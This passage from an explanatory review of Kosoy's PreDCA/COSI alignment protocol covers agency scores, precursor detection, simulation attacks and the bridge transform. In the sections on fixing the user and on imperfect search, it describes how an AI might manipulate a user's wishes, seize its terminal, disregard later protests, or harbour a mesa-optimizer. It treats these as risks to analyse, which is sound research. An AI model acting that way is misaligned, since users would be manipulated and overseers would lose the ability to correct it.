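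Kosoy finds the general objection unconvincing. She suspects that much of the research on human irrationality doesn't replicate, and she attributes the rest to limited information and computing power, random noise, or errors that would disappear in a suitable idealization. She also argues that alignment is a normative problem from the start, because anyone who asks whether an AI is good for people, or which AI they should build, is already treating people as agents with more or less definite values. She calls this the anthroposinepic view, from the Greek for "human" and "coherent", and compares it to the concept of the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

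The comparison works for the sun because every reasonable choice of particles puts the center in almost the same place. Her critics doubt that reasonable ways of making human values precise agree so closely. Kosoy allows that the theory may need extending if a person is several agents or has preferences that change over time, although such agents might cooperate so well that they act as one. She wants to understand the simplest model first and then test it against cognitive science.

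### Is "most intelligent" a normative assumption?

Kosoy makes both kinds of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Subtracting K(U) assumes something about which goals are likely, and looking for the highest score assumes something about how rational people are. An observer who chose the goal with the lowest score instead would not contradict any observation. Kosoy's definition therefore doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but Kosoy disagrees with them about how much one has to assume.

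In Kosoy's favor, her assumptions are few and general, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that a small set would be enough. Armstrong's later research agenda also has the AI do most of the work of inferring preferences, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, but people would still have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and learning method. Kosoy's rule could be one of those assumptions.

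People don't always want what they do most skillfully. A chess prodigy whose parents pushed her into the game might rather paint, which she does badly. Because her chess is much harder to match than her painting, the score would attribute to her a strong desire to win at chess. Kosoy could reply that the prodigy's policy also covers situations in which she is free to quit. If she would quit, less skilled players who kept playing could win as many games over a lifetime, and the score for winning would fall. Whether it would fall below the score for painting depends on the details of her policy.

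The definition also depends on what "intelligent" means. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, not a unified capacity, and that any way of summarizing it involves arbitrary choices. The argument applies most directly to measures like Legg and Hutter's, which average over many environments, and less to Kosoy's, which takes one goal at a time. Kosoy's measure still requires someone to choose how heavily to weigh computation and which language to measure program length in. Changing the language causes only a limited shift in ADAM, but that shift could decide whether the definition picks winning or winning with the blind spot.

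Kosoy also requires less of her definition than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem might suggest. In the forum discussion, a commenter objected that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so even a successful theory of intelligent agents wouldn't reveal which one an agent has. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behavior that optimizes the unknown utility function, not necessarily to infer the function itself. Copying the observed agent is enough if it is optimal, but the problem is difficult if the agent is optimal only given its limited computing power.

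Kosoy had stated a conjecture along these lines. It applies to any goal and beliefs, and any small margin ε. If a policy scores high enough on that goal and those beliefs, and equally high on a rival goal and beliefs, then the best policy for the rival should fall short by at most ε when judged by the original goal and beliefs. If so, an AI could safely act on any explanation with a high enough score. Kosoy came to think her formal statement was false, though another version might work. Even a correct version would show only that the high-scoring explanations agree with one another. If none of them included the prodigy's wish to paint, the AI could satisfy them all and still leave her playing chess.

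## How PreDCA would use the inferred goal, and the objections to the protocol

Kosoy's agency score applies to a person's whole policy, which nobody can observe directly. A camera would record the moves the chess player made, but not the moves she would have made in other positions. The AI also has to know which agent to help. In PreDCA, the AI handles both problems by looking for its user inside its hypotheses about the universe.

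*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the simplest version of the protocol. For each hypothesis, the AI:

1. works out which computations the universe runs and which of them are agents
2. looks for the user among those agents
3. discards the hypothesis if it contains no user, or more than one
4. infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to score the results under that hypothesis.

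Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.5 to a hypothesis in which its user wants to win at chess, 0.3 to one in which she would rather paint, and 0.2 to one with two possible users. It discards the last hypothesis. Coaching her in chess all day is worth 0.9 under the chess hypothesis and 0.1 under the painting one, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48. Dividing her day between chess and painting is worth 0.7 under the chess hypothesis and 0.6 under the painting one, so it scores 0.53, and the AI chooses it.

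Kosoy doubts that this is the best way to combine hypotheses. As a refinement, the AI could also infer each possible user's beliefs and then apply Nash bargaining among the users, which maximizes the product of their gains over a fallback. The fallback would be the policy from the simple version.

These steps specify what the AI should maximize but don't give an algorithm for doing so, and Kosoy describes even the specification as informal. She hopes a practical algorithm could approximate the result without going through every hypothesis, but nobody knows yet what that algorithm would be.

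### Finding the programs that are running

Most theories of learning agents describe the world in terms of what the agent does and sees. This can make strange ideas look simple. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of an AI that takes seriously the idea that a constant of physics will double when every pixel in its camera shows the same color. This idea has a short description in terms of pixels but an extremely long one in terms of particles. Such an AI could also mistake its instruments for its user. If sensors on a person's muscles send it signals, it may learn to care about the sensors rather than the person.

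Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel now call Formal Computational Realism, instead describes the universe from the outside, with the AI as one part of it. Each hypothesis covers physical facts and the outputs of programs, and the AI can be uncertain about both. The framework builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty for agents that cannot assume the true environment is among those they consider, as Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022). Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

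An operation called the bridge transform turns a hypothesis into beliefs about which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical universe would have been different had the program's output been different. When somebody multiplies 7 by 9 on a calculator, the display depends on the answer, so that computation is running. If nothing in the universe depended on the answer, the computation would not be running.

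In this theory a person is a program too. Once the AI has found the chess player's program, it has her entire policy, because the program determines what she would do in every position. But several programs may fit everything she has done and differ in positions she hasn't faced. In the 2022 version, the AI chooses the one with the highest agency score, so it could overestimate her skill. If she has never reached a position that reveals her blind spot, a program without the blind spot may score higher than her real one.

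The AI would also use more than outward behavior. Kosoy's theory allows for agents that run computations internally, and it requires those computations to physically take place. She suspects that a developed version would treat part of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs. That might help with cases like Alice's poker call, where two opposite motives produce the same action. However, Kosoy doesn't know where the boundary around a human agent would fall under the theory, which could be at the retina and muscles or somewhere inside the brain.

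### Finding the user

The "precursor" in PreDCA's name is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy. The person who switched the AI on is a precursor. Her cat is also one if it could have chewed through the power cable, as are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does cannot be a precursor, so the AI can't build a new agent and adopt that agent as its user.

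The definition has a gap when a hypothesis already implies that a certain person creates the AI. Supposing that the person doesn't create it then contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggests running the test on vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the AI's creation open. She lists possible holes in this definition among her main concerns about the protocol.

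To tell the user from the other precursors, the AI looks at how quickly and fully influence passes between itself and each agent. It measures how much information about its actions would reach the agent's observations if it acted at random, and does the same in the other direction. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who reads every character on its screen while a camera records much of what she does. During the AI's early history, no other agent is in such a short, tight causal loop with it.

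Any agent whose loop is tight enough counts as a user, so the threshold for tightness matters and no second agent must be in the room. Kosoy jokes that a mistake here would risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a machine merges a scientist with an insect.

In 2022, Kosoy also wanted a classifier that would sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant, perhaps using a rough model of the human brain. The AI would discard every hypothesis with a malign precursor and combine the utility functions of the human precursors. When she renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in 2023, she left out the classifier and no longer listed precursor detection as a separate step. She assumed a single user for simplicity and left groups as an exercise for the reader. She has since renamed the protocol Computational Superimitation (COSI).

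*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* objects that specifying a particular person with mathematical precision is close to impossible. A shortcut, such as defining the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, can backfire because the AI may seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's causal loop is a shortcut of this kind, but it refers to the AI's early history, so seizing the terminal later would not change who sat at it when the AI started. The definition could still be wrong in a way that nobody notices until the AI is running.

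### Fixing the user in the past

The AI infers the utility function from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence her. If it served her current wishes instead, it could make its task easier by changing them. For example, it might persuade the chess player to want to lose, since losing is much easier to arrange. This would gain it nothing under PreDCA, because the utility function is that of her earlier self, who wanted to win. PreDCA also has no reward button or feedback channel for the AI to tamper with.

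The AI has to reconstruct the past from surviving evidence, such as photographs or the things in a person's house. One reader asked what would happen if somebody destroyed or faked this evidence. Martín Soto, who had written a summary of PreDCA, answered that tampering leaves traces too and that a sufficiently capable AI would find them. The reader wasn't sure that enough traces would always survive.

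Taking the user's goal from the past also raises the worry that the AI would lock in present values. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), Soto grants that the lock-in wouldn't be crude, since if the user wants future generations to make their own decisions, her utility function will give weight to that. But the AI would work from messy patterns of behavior rather than a small set of well-understood values, and Soto expects this to permanently affect the future.

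Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that an AI should serve people's current preferences, which may include humanity's long-term flourishing, and that there is no separate standard for it to meet. Kosoy didn't dispute this reading.

Her reply is convincing only if the AI infers the goal correctly. If it inferred the wrong goal, it would treat the user's later protests as evidence about the program the user used to be, but it would have no other reason to heed them. Kosoy listed this as a weakness in 2022. Once the AI is confident that it has found its users, it defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She thinks tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger, but she is pessimistic about making AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, because she finds the concept unnatural and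 hard to formalize.

### Simulated worlds and the agreement conjecture

Kosoy considers an AI aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still end up with better beliefs than the user, because it can start from hers and then learn from evidence that she doesn't have. If it started from very different beliefs, it could have the right goal and still do something that she would consider disastrous.

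Kosoy's main example is the acausal attack, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that favors simple hypotheses may find the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation simpler than a description of the real universe and its own place in it. Someone who wanted to influence our world would therefore have a reason to simulate powerful AIs in a faithful imitation of reality and reward them at a crucial moment for acting as the attacker wished. The attacker doesn't have to exist in our universe, because the attack only requires the AI to find the simulation hypothesis likely. PreDCA adds the danger that the AI might identify the attacker as its user.

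The 2022 classifier was supposed to remove such hypotheses. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition could be precise enough, since there are a vast number of possible attackers and some may closely resemble humans. Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the classifier was necessary. A simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including how the user and the AI respond to each other. The real user's loop is therefore still there, and if the simulator's loop is tight enough for the simulator to count as a user too, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it.

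Soto then suggested that a simulator could make tiny changes where the AI is still uncertain, for instance in the user's brain, to slow her side of the loop. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the user within the threshold. Kosoy was more worried about a simulation whose copy of the user is too coarse to register as an agent, because the simulator could then be the only user. One remedy would be to let coarse copies count as possible users, but Kosoy hasn't worked out the mathematics.

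Kosoy's more general defense is a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. Agents that describe the world from their own viewpoint may disagree even under these conditions. For example, if Alice is far more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to simulate her experience than his, so she should give more credence to living in a simulation than he does. An AI and its user could disagree for the same reason.

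If Alice and Bob are physicalist agents and Alice watches Bob closely, a simulation that fools Alice has to include Bob. Bob identifies himself with a computation, wherever it runs, so he should expect to be in that simulation as often as she does. The conjecture doesn't imply that their shared belief is true. An AI that wrongly believed it was in a simulation would still meet Kosoy's criterion if its user's beliefs led to the same conclusion given the same evidence.

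Nobody has proved the conjecture, and in 2022 Kosoy thought it might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, because the theorem could guarantee that the AI would come to share the user's goals only if it already shared them. It is also unclear whether humans are physicalist agents. If they aren't, Kosoy would need a different kind of AI that describes the world from the user's viewpoint, and she has only an early sketch of it. The AI's prior will also differ somewhat from the user's, which matters little if the AI can learn from its mistakes, but some real-world mistakes are irreversible.

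### Which computations count

Soto also argues that the bridge transform detects which programs' outputs the universe contains information about, rather than which programs are running. Suppose one program tries to prove a set of axioms consistent by finding a model of it, and another looks for a contradiction. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Even if only the first is running, a different result for the second would imply a different result for the first, and so a different universe. The bridge transform would therefore count both as running.

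In a later exchange, Soto added a third program. It simulates a person in a room who receives an electric shock if a computer there finds a contradiction, and its output is whether the person screams. Running the model-finding program is enough to determine that output. Kosoy said that running the model-finding program wouldn't create a person in pain, because a simulated person would produce many other outputs along the way, and the bridge transform wouldn't find those if only the model-finding program were running. Soto accepted this. Kosoy does think that a program functionally equivalent to an uploaded person is also that person, however differently its code is written.

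A stronger objection from Soto is that the theory has no well-defined number of times that a computation runs, so it can't distinguish one simulation of a happy day from two identical ones. Soto says Kosoy has good philosophical arguments that reality works this way. But a user might still care about the number of copies, and the AI couldn't represent that part of her goal.

The theory's most serious problem was the monotonicity principle, under which the AI could value running a computation but could not count any computation as bad. It arose from the way the bridge transform interacted with the worst-case rule. The original transform always allowed for the possibility that more computations were running than the physical facts required, possibly all of them. If the AI prevented a painful simulation, the worst case was that the simulation was running anyway, so preventing it brought no benefit.

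Kosoy outlined a solution in a forum post, and Marcus Ogren published one in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025. His "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows, and leaves out those that only add more computations. The table shows its effect on a simple choice. The AI loses one point if a happy day doesn't run or if a painful day does, and it tries to minimize its worst-case loss.

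| Computation | AI's choice | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy day | Run it | 0 | 0 |
| Happy day | Prevent it | 1 | 1 |
| Painful day | Run it | 1 | 1 |
| Painful day | Prevent it | 1 | 0 |

Under the original transform, the AI has no reason to prevent the painful day. This could be a problem in practice, because an AI might simulate people in detail just to predict what they will do. Kosoy had hoped that it might not matter much, because the AI would seldom have a strong incentive to run such computations. Under the new transform, the AI can treat the suffering in its own simulations as bad and use rougher predictions instead.

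Soto had expected that removing monotonicity would take a theoretical breakthrough, but the fix turned out to be fairly limited in scope. Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a consistent hypothesis about computations, and that applying it a second time changes nothing. Kosoy, who had called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework, thinks the solution seems satisfactory. The solution doesn't give a count of copies.

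### Imperfect search

AI researchers worry that training may produce a mesa-optimizer, a part of the system that pursues goals of its own. Kosoy argued in 2022 that PreDCA addresses this worry because the AI learns only hypotheses and then calculates its policy from them. A hostile optimizer would have to be inside a hypothesis, where it would look like a simulator, so the defenses against simulators would apply. She added that current systems often don't separate learning from control so cleanly.

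But a real AI could not examine every hypothesis. It would need shortcuts to decide which ones to consider and how to revise them, and readers pointed out that an optimizer could arise in these shortcuts. The optimizer could then steer the AI toward hypotheses that are wrong about the user in ways that serve its own goal. Soto's main worry is similar. The AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses to find the true one, and if people have to remove the dangerous ones, they may face the original alignment problem again.

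Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured on good grounds, to find the correct hypothesis with high probability. It would not rely on heuristics of unknown quality. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning methods. She believes that deep learning has such guarantees too, although nobody knows what they are. Researchers would have to discover them and adapt them to the protocol, or invent a different algorithm. In response to Soto's point about the variety of possible attacks, she said that cryptographers also face a vast range of attacks, yet design protocols that withstand all of them under stated assumptions.

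One reader concluded that PreDCA solves the problem of mesa-optimizers by assuming a future theory that solves it. Soto also found the answer underwhelming, and thought people should be suspicious of optimism about it until Kosoy published the missing piece. The comparison with cryptography shows that a defense can exist even when there are many attacks. But cryptographers can state exactly what their protocols do and which assumptions they depend on, and PreDCA hasn't reached that stage.

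### From specification to working system

Kosoy plans to develop the general theory of agents first, and the protocol mostly afterwards. The informal description would become a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a model that somebody could conceivably build, and finally a real system. In an undated funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls the protocol one candidate approach. Her group then consisted of herself and Appel, and mainly studied how agents learn, reason about their own computations, and deal with one another.

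*The hard core of alignment* warns that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. Its author hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy answered that she hopes to build one based on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is much further developed and her group has tested the assumptions against other sciences and in small working models. She would also want to be sure that she could no longer wait for stronger evidence, because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would bind her own group. Without one, she doesn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she thinks will never come.
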